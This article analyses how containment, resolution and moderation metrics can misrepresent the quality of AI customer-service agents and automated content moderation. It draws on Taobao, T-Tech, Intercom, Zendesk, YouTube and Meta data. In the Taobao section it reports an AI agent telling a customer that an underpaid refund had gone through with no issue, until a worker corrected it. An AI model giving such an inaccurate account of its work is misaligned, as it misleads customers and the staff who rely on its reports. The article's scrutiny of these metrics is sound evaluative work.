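The company can change its reported results without improving any answers. Suppose it counts a customer's silence as a resolution unless the customer comes back within a set window, and it recognises every customer who returns. Of the 1,500 who return, 150 do so within two hours, 600 within a day, 1,050 within three days, 1,350 within a week and all of them within 30 days.

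| Window | Returns it catches | Repeat-contact rate among the 7,000 | Reported resolution rate among all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 150 | 2.1% | 68.5% |
| 24 hours | 600 | 8.6% | 64.0% |
| 72 hours | 1,050 | 15.0% | 59.5% |
| 7 days | 1,350 | 19.3% | 56.5% |
| 30 days | 1,500 | 21.4% | 55.0% |

A manager can cut the repeat-contact rate by more than half by shortening the window from a week to a day. The bot actually solved 42% of the cases, and even the 30-day window overstates this by 13 percentage points because it misses people who give up and never come back. A long window can also count new problems as repeat contacts, since someone who calls three weeks later may be calling about something else. The right length depends on the service. For example, a customer who expects a refund in five working days can't know after 72 hours that it has failed to arrive.

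The resolution rate also depends on how customers come back. Suppose 500 of the 1,500 reopen the old chat and the other 1,000 phone, email or start a new chat. A rule like Intercom's, which deducts only returns to the same conversation, would put the rate at 65% however long the company waited. If the company then stopped customers from replying in old chats, those 500 would have to start new ones and the rate would go back up to 70%. Zendesk's earlier rules had a similar gap because they counted automated resolutions per conversation, not per user.

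To catch these returns, the company has to match customers across its phone, email and chat records. A contributor to an Intercom user forum discussion, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), suggests checking for any new contact within 72 hours of a resolution and again at seven days, and reading a sample to see whether the problem was the same. This works only for customers the company can identify. In one of Goerz's sample reports, half of the bot's users haven't logged in.

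Hiding the transfer button has a larger effect because it changes what happens to customers. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 people who used to get a transfer can no longer find the button. The bot can't help them, so 400 phone the staff and 600 give up.

| | Staff only | Bot | Bot with hidden button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | – | 70% | 80% |
| Cost on the dashboard | $80,000 | $34,000 | $26,000 |
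| Cost including returns | $80,000 | $46,000 | $41,200 |
| Cases solved | 8,500 | 8,025 | 7,515 |
| Cost per solved case | $9.41 | $5.73 | $5.48 |

Containment and all three cost figures improve, while the number of cases the company solves falls by another 510. Some existing metrics would show part of this problem. Zendesk counts every conversation that doesn't end in escalation as deflected, even if it ended with the bot's default reply. But it also offers a stricter measure, "AI agent-handled", which excludes any conversation with an escalation attempt, even a failed one. This measure would exclude customers who type "agent" and never reach a person, but it might still count those who look for a button, don't find one and leave.

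A company can also change which conversations it counts. Goerz describes 1,000 chat sessions, of which 300 contain only a greeting or a test message. The bot handles 525 of the other 700 without a transfer. That is 52.5% of all sessions but 75% of those in which someone asked a real question. Goerz reasonably prefers the second figure, since the bot had nothing to solve in the other 300 sessions. But a company that switches from the first figure to the second between reports will appear to have improved greatly, even if the bot performs no better.

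### Why sellers count silence

Sellers have a reasonable argument for assumed resolutions, because many people who get the right answer leave without saying so. If only half of the 4,200 customers helped by the invented company's bot confirmed that they were satisfied, a rule that required confirmation would give a resolution rate of 21%, half the true figure. Counting silence as success gives a rate that is too high, and the seller can't work out the true rate from the chats alone.

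Simple rules also make bills easier to check. Raje told Martin that Salesforce chose a deterministic definition to minimise disputes, and that it can give buyers full transcripts to check that it applied the rules correctly. A buyer can confirm that a customer said nothing for two hours, whereas people could reasonably disagree about whether an answer was good enough. But the transcripts show only whether Salesforce followed its rule, and don't entitle the buyer to a refund if a silent customer was unhappy.

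Paying per resolution also compares well with the alternatives. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists a charge of $2 per conversation alongside the $2 per Help Agent resolution. Under the per-conversation plan, the invented company would pay $20,000 for its 10,000 conversations, whether or not the bot helped anyone. Under the per-resolution plan, it would pay $14,000 if all 7,000 conversations that the bot ended met the definition. It would owe nothing for the 3,000 that the bot passed to staff, except where the customer's final feedback was explicitly positive.

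Intercom also charges $0.99 for some transfers, when Fin carries out a procedure that the buyer has set up to end with a handoff. Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes* justifies this by saying that handling a complex interaction and passing it on with context can be the right result for the business. A prepared handoff does save staff time, but Intercom calls both this and a resolution an "outcome", so a company's outcome rate can rise without the bot solving more problems.

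Zendesk criticises rivals on this point and says a resolution isn't "a conversation that simply ends". It backs this up to some extent by not charging for contained conversations, where its judge finds that the customer left without a satisfactory answer.

Charging per resolution still gives sellers a reason to discourage transfers. A seller charging $0.99 for each conversation the bot ends would bill the invented company $6,930 with the button visible and $7,920 with it hidden. But the buyer can decide when the bot should escalate, and Fin by default hands over customers who ask for a person or show frustration. A seller whose bot annoys people may also lose the account. These restraints work best when buyers check what happened to the customers whose conversations they paid for.

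Few buyers seem to have checked this thoroughly. evidueMaker, the user who started the discussion on Intercom's forum, was considering building a product to audit resolutions and wanted to know whether the share of customers who come back through another channel was closer to 2% or 20%. One participant had audited Fin at a company with about 2,000 conversations a month and typically found only a handful of resolutions in which the customer was still struggling, including some in which the customer had come back through a separate channel. The participant mostly blamed the customers, who had ignored the bot's directions or disliked a correct answer. This result is encouraging for Intercom, but it comes from a single company, and the participant didn't describe how the audit searched for returns. By late November 2026, nobody in the discussion had reported a rate from matching Fin's resolutions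 with phone and email records.

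## Field experiments in customer service

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has the records that the contributors to Intercom's forum lacked. Its support logs identify each customer, so it can tell when someone comes back with the same problem. In August 2024 it also ran an experiment on its shopping platform Taobao, where it randomly assigned support workers to work with or without an AI agent. Later differences between the groups are therefore probably due to the AI and not to the workers or their customers.

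### An AI agent on Taobao

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report experimental results for 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba paid these remote gig workers by the chat. Taobao labelled chats about standard problems as eligible for the AI and all others as ineligible. From August 15 to August 31, an AI agent built on a large language model answered the eligible chats of the 302 workers in the treatment group. These workers supervised the AI, could take over at any time and handled the ineligible chats themselves. The 345 workers in the control group handled both kinds of chat without the AI.

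Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed from the first half of August. They measured how long chats lasted, how customers rated them on a five-point scale and how many customers came back with the same problem within seven days.

| | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat-contact rate | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible chats | 5.8% | 15.5% shorter | +2.3 points (not significant) | −0.412 |
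| Ineligible chats | 94.2% | 1.8% shorter | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.091 |
| All chats | 100% | 3.1% shorter | +0.3 points (not significant) | +0.055 (not significant) |

The paper reports that eligible chats became 16.8% shorter, but this is a logarithmic estimate, equivalent to an ordinary decrease of about 15.5%. The other durations given here for this experiment are converted the same way.

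The fall in ratings is large, equivalent to four in ten of the customers who rated an eligible chat giving one star less. Only 17% of all chats received a rating, and unanswered surveys can bias such results. But customers in both groups were about equally likely to leave a rating, before and during the trial, so a change in the response rate probably doesn't explain the fall.

The repeat-contact rate is evidence against the strongest claim of hidden harm, that AI agents finish quickly because they leave many more problems unsolved. Across the whole experiment, 43% of chats led to a repeat contact. The AI's estimated effect on eligible chats was an increase of 2.3 percentage points (95% interval −0.6 to 5.2). If the AI had failed an extra fifth of its customers, the rate should have risen much more, unless most of those customers gave up.

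A small increase is still plausible. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis using hourly instead of daily averages, they found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 percentage points, which would be one more returning customer for every 40 eligible chats.

### Why the average looked fine

A manager who looked only at Taobao's overall rating would not have noticed the fall. Eligible chats were such a small part of the total that a drop of 0.412 points moved the average by only

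0.058 × (−0.412) ≈ −0.024

The margin of error on the overall rating was about 0.065 points either way, so this shift would have been too small to detect even if nothing else had changed. But the ineligible chats also improved, which moved the average by

0.942 × 0.091 ≈ +0.086

Together these give a rise of 0.062 points, close to the 0.055 that Wang and colleagues estimated. The calculation is approximate because it assumes customers were equally likely to rate both kinds of chat.

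The overall rating was accurate. Far more customers got slightly better service than got noticeably worse service, and a company might reasonably accept that tradeoff. But it would need separate figures for eligible chats to know it was making that tradeoff.

If the AI handled more of the chats and both effects stayed the same size, the overall rating would start to fall once the AI's share passed about 18%, and at 50% it would be down by 0.16 points. The effects would probably change, though, because workers with fewer chats might serve those customers even better, while the AI might struggle with less standard problems. A company that tries an AI agent on a few percent of its chats therefore can't assume that an average that held steady in the trial will do so when it expands the system.

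Wang and colleagues attribute the gain on ineligible chats to closer attention from workers. Taobao's workers usually handle about three chats at once, and those with the AI switched away from their ineligible chats less often. The difference was small, about six seconds less time away per chat.

Pay may also have contributed. Under the new process, workers earned a quality bonus on ineligible chats, while their pay for eligible chats depended only on volume. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that workers paid this way will put more effort into the chats that carry the quality bonus.

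### When a person takes over

Two programs monitored the AI's chats. One looked for requests beyond the AI's abilities and triggered what Wang and colleagues call technical escalations. The other looked for signs of frustration and triggered emotional escalations. Workers could also take over on their own initiative.

Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar chats that control workers had handled alone. The matching criteria included the type of problem, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past record.

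| What happened in the AI's chat | Share | Duration | Repeat-contact rate | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 35.0% | 48% shorter | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.858 |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 21% longer | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 10% longer | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |

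In technical escalations, workers made up for the AI's limits, but this took extra time. In one chat that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. A worker took over, found that the customer had left a service fee out of the refund request, and refunded the rest.

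Emotional escalations had the worst outcomes, but the comparison probably exaggerates how much the AI contributed to them. The matching used information from before or at the start of each chat, whereas the software classified a chat as an emotional escalation because the customer became frustrated later. Some of these customers would have become frustrated with a human worker too, while many customers in the matched chats presumably stayed calm.

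Looking only at chats without an escalation should favour the AI, because it excludes those in which a worker or a program detected trouble. Ratings for these chats still fell by 0.858 points, which, weighted by their share of all chats, accounts for about two-thirds of the total fall. Only these chats would count towards a containment rate, which would be 35% here. A manager who checked that rate against repeat contacts would find nothing wrong, because these customers came back about as often as those in the matched chats.

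Wang and colleagues think that these customers probably disliked how the AI communicated, and that it resolved their problems about as well as a person would have. Some evidence suggests that style alone can lower satisfaction. Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward*, showed 386 people a written exchange with an AI sales or service representative. Average satisfaction was 4.91 when the AI made small talk and 5.79 when it did not, and in a further experiment they traced much of the difference to awkwardness. However, these participants only read a dialogue and had no refund at stake.

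Some Taobao customers may also have given a low rating because the AI hadn't solved their problem, then given up. Neither ratings nor repeat contacts can rule this out. Alibaba would have to check a sample of cases to see whether customers received what they were owed.

#### The timing of the takeover

Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, after the customer's mood had worsened. Technical escalations came much earlier, as did takeovers that workers started themselves. After an emotional escalation, workers sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 in the other two groups, and a language model that graded their messages rated them less likely to take the initiative in explaining or following up. Their empathy scores were about the same in all three groups.

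Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they thought the chat was beyond saving. The pay rules can't fully explain this difference, since the same rules applied to technical escalations, where workers did more.

This suggests that companies should set their software to escalate at the first signs of frustration. The evidence for that is weaker than for the overall fall in ratings, because Alibaba did not randomise when workers stepped in. They may have stepped in early on chats that were easier to rescue. A company could test the idea by lowering the threshold for escalation in a random half of its chats.

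Alibaba could also assign some workers only to supervise the AI, so they would notice trouble sooner. Wang and colleagues warn that these workers might lose touch with ordinary customer problems and become exhausted from dealing with angry customers. The company might also lose the improvement in ineligible chats, which came from workers who did both jobs.

The experiment used a 2024 AI system that needed human help in nearly two-thirds of its chats. Language models have improved greatly since then, so a current system might need less help and get better ratings. The trial also lasted only 17 days, which gave workers little time to learn how to supervise the AI and customers little time to get used to it. Alibaba extended the system to all its workers the day after the trial ended, which left no holdout group for testing whether the fall in ratings lasted.

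### When AI assists the worker

Alibaba had tested a different arrangement earlier that year, in which workers kept control of every chat and AI made suggestions. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. The worker could send the suggested text, edit it or ignore it. Alibaba gave the tool to 2,895 of 5,940 workers for four weeks in January and February 2024. All of them had been in the job for less than a year.

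Access to the tool cut the time workers took to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the chat by 1.1%. Average ratings rose by 0.042 points, and the share of one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.2 percentage points. Workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the tool had roughly four times the effect of having access to it, raising ratings by about 0.18 points.

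The repeat-contact rate, measured over three days in this trial, didn't change. Ni and colleagues point out that the tool didn't change Alibaba's rules on refunds and exchanges, so a worker who diagnosed a problem faster could still offer only the same solutions.

The same may be true of the later experiment, in which the AI agent followed the same standard procedures as the workers. If many customers come back because they dislike what the rules allow, the repeat-contact rate will not readily reflect a change in the quality of the conversation, although it did change after emotional escalations.

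#### Who gains from assistance

Ni and colleagues also divided workers into five groups by their average rating before the trial. With access to the tool, the bottom fifth gained 0.812 points, while the top fifth lost 0.283 points and their repeat-contact rate rose by 0.9 percentage points. When top workers used the tool, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly in the later stages of a conversation, after the tool's role had ended. Their customers were also more likely to come back within ten minutes.

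The sizes of the two rating effects should be treated with caution. Workers' unusually low or high ratings in one month tend to move back toward the average in the next, with or without AI. Comparing workers who had the tool with control workers in the same group should remove this drift. But the average rating of the bottom workers with the tool rose from 2.184 to 2.981, an increase almost exactly equal to the estimated effect. If the estimate is right, similar workers without the tool barely improved, which would be surprising.

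The raw averages for the top fifth raise the same doubt. These workers' ratings fell by 0.162 points, less than the estimated effect, which implies that top workers without the tool improved. This doesn't show that the result is wrong, because averages and regression estimates are not strictly comparable. After the change, the top fifth still had much higher ratings than the bottom fifth.

The best-known study of AI assistance is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined technical support for business customers. Their main measure was the number of problems agents resolved per hour. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), productivity rose by 15% overall and by up to 30% among less experienced agents. Ni and colleagues note that satisfaction and resolution rates changed little on average, so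 agents resolved more problems without an obvious loss of quality.

AI assistance doesn't always help the least skilled workers most. *AI and jobs* also describes a telemarketing experiment with 40 sales agents, in which the more skilled agents gained more from a chatbot's help. The less skilled agents reported stress and lower morale.

In *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (2026), Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied an earlier assistant that suggested replies to agents. Their experiment covered 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. Agents who received suggestions responded 22% faster, and customers' messages became more positive. The company gave agents access on different dates during 2021. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* reports that agents' experience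 and workload did not predict when they got access, which supports treating the timing as random.

The benefit depended on why customers had got in touch. Their mood improved noticeably when they wanted to cancel a subscription, because the AI helped agents find out the reason and suggest alternatives. It barely improved when they were complaining again about problems such as recurring delivery failures. Better messages did not fix the deliveries, and these repeat complaints are a clear example of failure demand.

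Zhang and Narayandas also found that after a chatbot had failed, customers who got a reply too quickly suspected that they were still talking to a bot, and a longer delay improved their mood. On Taobao, by contrast, workers replied most slowly after emotional escalations, which had the worst ratings. A pause may reassure customers that a person is reading their messages, but workers still have to make an effort to solve the problem.

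The two Alibaba experiments suggest that using AI to assist workers is less risky for customers than using it to replace them. Average ratings rose slightly when workers used AI suggestions and fell sharply in the chats that the AI handled itself. The comparison isn't exact, because the assistance trial involved only new workers and a broad range of after-sales problems, while the AI agent handled a narrow set of standard ones. Assistance also saved much less time, so a company that wants large savings will still be tempted to replace workers.

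### What the AI replaces

Most companies that introduce an AI agent today already have a bot, so the fair comparison is with the old bot, and the results can be much better. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent at the technology company T-Tech against a scripted bot that answered questions about a referral programme. The eight-day trial had about 17,500 conversations in each group.

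| | Scripted bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed conversations with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

In this trial, both the proxy metric and the measured quality improved. The error rate would not have fallen by almost two-thirds if the AI had raised the proxy metric just by making people harder to reach. But the trial doesn't show how the AI compares with a human operator, and more than a quarter of customers still came back within two days.

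An earlier trial of several versions of the agent showed that judgements of style can mislead. One version had learned to follow the operators' standard answers more closely, and an automated judge rated it better in 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. In use, it closed a smaller share of conversations without an operator than the version T-Tech eventually chose (78.6% against 84.4%), and reviewers found that it made more critical errors.

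A proxy metric can also make a successful change look like a failure. When a large telecommunications company replaced its automated phone menu with a voice-based AI system, more customers asked for a person, which would have lowered the containment rate. That increase was temporary, while complaints fell and stayed down. Wang and colleagues cite the experiment as a mixed result, because customers complained more and asked for a person more often when the system failed to recognise their speech. Complaints can also fall because customers expect less, but that seems less likely when customers can easily ask for a person and more of them do.

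Sometimes a metric changes much more than the service does. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a randomised test of a new conversational assistant with about 2,700 users. The share of replies that offered to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, and the share that routed users to a person at their request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. But the rate at which users reached a person fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. A company that counted only the assistant's replies might have reported a large drop in escalations, even though its staff still had almost as many customers to deal with.

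Comparisons with human staff remain rarer. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov et al., 2026) reports one at T-Tech with about 15,000 customers in each group. The automated system learned from records of operators' clicks and typing. Before it sent a message or closed a case, a second model estimated whether the action was correct, and the system passed uncertain cases to an operator.

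Operators spent 39% less time per customer, down from 227 to 139 seconds. The system completed 45% of sessions without an operator, although this includes sessions in which the customer stopped replying before a time limit. Operators graded how correctly cases had been resolved, without knowing which group each case came from, and found no statistically significant difference in quality.

This is good evidence that automation can save a lot of labour without an obvious loss of quality, even with a fairly small model from 2024. Blind grading avoids the problem of silent customers and measures the outcome more directly than a rating does. But it doesn't show how customers felt about the service, and the Taobao experiment found the damage there. T-Tech's system, unlike Taobao's, hands a case to an operator when its confidence in the next step is low. This difference may matter because the operator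 can act before a wrong answer reaches the customer.

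## Content moderation with fewer human reviewers

Alibaba and T-Tech could compare customers who dealt with an AI system with similar customers who did not. Social media companies rarely publish such comparisons, but the pandemic made a rough one possible in March 2020, when YouTube and Facebook sent their reviewers home. Many reviewers could not do the work there, so both companies had to rely on software for much more of their moderation.

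### The reviewers go home

YouTube had to either leave up more of the videos its software flagged or remove them without the usual human check, and it mostly removed them. In August 2020 the company said it had knowingly accepted lower accuracy on sensitive subjects such as violent extremism and child safety. The results appear in its transparency reports.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
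|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

YouTube removed more videos that quarter than in any before it, so a manager scored on removals would have looked very successful, but reinstatements nearly quadrupled. The table doesn't show how many removals were wrong, because users appealed fewer than 3% of them and those appeals are a biased sample. Users also had less reason than usual to appeal, since YouTube generally did not issue strikes (penalties that can lead to the loss of a channel) for videos that no person had reviewed. In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was returning more of the moderation work to people.

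Facebook, by contrast, depended heavily on people to judge posts about suicide and self-injury, and without them it removed far fewer. On Instagram, removals in this category fell from 1.3 million to about 275,000 in a quarter, then recovered as reviewers came back. Instagram's removals of posts that sexualised or exploited children also fell by about half. Over the same months, Facebook's removals of hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, partly because the company extended its detection software to more languages. The proactive rate for hate speech rose from 89% to 95%.

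The company also had too few people to label samples that quarter, so it could not calculate the prevalence of nudity or violent content. Prevalence was its best measure of what users were seeing, and the company needed that measure most during that quarter.

The 2020 figures don't isolate the effect of losing reviewers. People spent more time online during lockdowns and posted different things, and YouTube changed how much certainty it required before removing a video. If it had required more certainty with the same software, it would have removed fewer videos wrongly and left more harmful ones up. The figures do show that removals can rise or fall sharply for reasons that have little to do with how well a platform protects its users.

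### A 97% proactive rate

By 2021 Facebook was publishing a proactive rate of about 97% for hate speech. That October the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. They showed that a senior engineer had estimated in 2019 that Facebook's automated systems removed posts accounting for only 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3% to 5%. It also estimated that the systems removed 0.6% of the content that broke Facebook's rules on violence and incitement.

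The published and internal figures could both be right, because they have different denominators. Suppose users post 1,000 pieces of hate speech that all get the same number of views. Facebook removes 40 of them, 39 found by its software and one reported by a user. Its proactive rate is 39 out of 40, or 97.5%, while 960 posts stay up. If Facebook had ignored the user's report, the rate would have been 100%.

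A platform can therefore raise its proactive rate by making user reports less effective. In 2019, according to the Journal, Facebook cut the hours reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made those complaints harder to file. Saving money was a motive, but the changes also made the software look better in the published statistics.

Software is most likely to miss hate speech that depends on context. In one case the Oversight Board reviewed, a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about "curtains that hang themselves". Meta's systems failed to recognise this as a call for transgender people to kill themselves, although the user had declared hostility to transgender people in their profile.

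Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied that removals were the wrong thing to focus on. The prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05% of views, and Facebook also limited the reach of posts it suspected but did not remove. This was a reasonable defence, but low prevalence doesn't show that removals worked. If automated removals prevented 4% of the views that hate speech would otherwise have received, prevalence without them would have been 0.05 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.052%. Most of the decline would then have to come from something else, such as reduced reach.

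### Meta removes less

In January 2025, Meta decided that its systems were removing too much content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, an enforcement precision of 80% to 90%. Meta turned off the automated systems that made the most mistakes, required more certainty before removing a post, and relied more on user reports for less serious violations.

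According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025), Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. Spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter, and the proactive rate fell in many categories. Unusually, the company had deliberately let its proxy metrics get worse and presented this as better service.

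Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. In December, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide figures for precision, which were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

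#### What precision leaves out

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts a day, 800 of them correctly. It then requires more certainty before removing a post, and removes 400 a day, 364 of them correctly. Users still post as much rule-breaking content as before.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 400 |
| Removed correctly | 800 | 364 |
| Removed wrongly | 200 | 36 |
| Enforcement precision | 80% | 91% |

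Wrongful removals fall by 82% and precision rises by 11 percentage points, but 436 more violations stay up. For each wrongful removal it avoids, the platform leaves up between two and three violating posts it would previously have removed. Wrongful removals silence people and can lead to penalties on their accounts, so this might be a good trade if the posts left up are mild insults, but it would be a bad one if they are threats.

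Better software could also have raised precision to 91%. A platform that removed 934 posts, 850 of them correctly, would have the same precision, fewer mistakes and 50 fewer violations left up. Meta improved some classifiers and turned others off. An outsider would need an estimate of the violations Meta missed to tell how much each change contributed.

The choice of denominator also affects how serious the mistakes seem. Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025, and that about one in ten removals was wrong. The first figure would be low for almost any moderation system, because most posts are things nobody would think of removing, such as holiday pictures. Particle News gives Meta's count for the quarter as at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

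#### What users saw

Prevalence, the share of content views that are of violating content, should have risen if users were seeing the violations that Meta no longer removed. In most categories it stayed about the same through the first half of 2026, which is evidence that Meta had been removing many posts that few people would have seen or that broke no rule. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

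Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the main exception. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which covers the end of 2025, and the company's other reports trace it as follows.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
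| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Reviewer training and new review procedures |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, but the increase has several causes. Meta conceded that its attempt to reduce mistakes had exposed users to more violent content in the second quarter of 2025, and it took further measures in response. The higher figure for the third quarter came largely from a change in how reviewers labelled the samples. Comparing only the first and last rows would probably overstate how much of the increase was due to Meta's enforcement.

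### Changed rules and changed enforcement

In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on some speech about immigrants, women and transgender people, limited proactive enforcement to the most serious violations, and went back to showing users more discussion of current events, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. Each change could affect the figures differently.

Looser rules reduce the number of violations even if people post the same things as before. An insult that Meta removed in 2024 might have been permitted in 2025, so reviewers measuring prevalence would no longer label it as hateful conduct, and removing it would count as a mistake. Prevalence and precision for hateful conduct therefore cannot be compared before and after January 2025, and the fall in removals to 3.4 million includes both newly permitted speech and missed violations.

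Meta's rewrite mainly concerned hateful conduct, so it affected the figures for violent and graphic content less. But those figures don't show what happens when a company replaces people with software, because Meta had switched off some of its software and asked users to report more. If anything, the increase that Meta traced to its own changes is evidence that automated removal had been protecting people.

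#### Threats against members of Congress

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, tried to measure the effect of Meta's 2025 changes from outside the company. Its study, *Safety Off*, appeared in June 2026. According to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026), the researchers collected nearly eight million Facebook comments from the six months before and the six months after the changes, all directed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives. Two OpenAI language models classified the comments, and people checked the results and found them about 79% accurate.

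Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026) reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, but Ynet reports that the total sample also grew, from 2.2 million comments to 5.6 million. Dividing the counts by these totals gives the rates in the last two columns.

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
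|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

Most of the increase in abuse came from the increase in comments. The number of bullying comments more than doubled, but the rate per comment did not rise. The number of threats quadrupled, and their rate rose by about two-thirds. The rate is the fairer measure of moderation, although the count matters more to a politician who receives four times as many threats. Meta was also partly responsible for the extra comments because it had begun recommending more political posts.

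The rise in the rate of threats is harder to explain by changed rules, since calls to murder politicians were still against the rules. Weaker enforcement is a plausible cause. Ynet reports that Meta's automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million pieces to 17.2 million over the same two periods, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Angrier politics may also have contributed, and the study had no comparison group, such as comments about the same politicians on a platform that had not changed its enforcement.

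If about a fifth of the flagged comments were harmless in both periods, as the 79% accuracy figure suggests, the counts would be too high but the proportional increase would be about right. The timing of the data collection could matter more. If CCDH gathered all the comments at the same time, Meta and the commenters would have had longer to delete the older abuse, making the earlier period look less abusive than it was.

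According to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), Meta responded that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase in 2025, and that it could not address the study's claims because it had not received the report before publication. WIRED reported that Meta had received examples of the comments in advance, and many of them disappeared shortly before the study came out. Meta's figure on hateful conduct does not contradict the study, because it covers all views on the platform, of which comments to 100 politicians account for a tiny part, and is based on the looser rules. Threats also belong to a separate category, violence and incitement, which Meta did not mention in its reply.

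### Language models replace reviewers

Meta's next change is a better test of automation because the company kept its rules the same. In May 2025, it was already using language models to clear harmless posts from reviewers' queues. That December, it planned to move to more advanced models "over the next few years". On March 19, 2026, it announced that it would rely less on outside contractors. These had included companies such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

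Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes how staff check whether a model is ready by comparing its decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers. Meta lets the model make decisions on real posts only after it has consistently beaten the existing methods. People still write the rules, evaluate the models and decide the most consequential cases, including final appeals from users whose accounts Meta has disabled.

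Meta also published early results. In tests on adult sexual solicitation, the AI caught more than twice as much rule-breaking content as human reviewers did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%. Another system stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. User reports of accounts impersonating celebrities fell by 80%, although reports could also fall if users got tired of filing them.

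The change then happened faster than Meta had suggested. On June 25, 2026, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of the requests for human review. According to heise online's summary of the report, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the models were to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. This Financial Times figure refers to review work on certain content, although Hutchinson's headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), applies it to the reviewers themselves.

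Accounts of the article also differ on when the first half of the work moved to AI. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025, while *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, says 2026. The later date fits Meta's statements better, since the company was only beginning to deploy the new systems in March 2026.

#### Thirteen percent fewer errors

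People familiar with the plan told the Financial Times that it could save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and cited quality instead. It said that in tests since March, language models had made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

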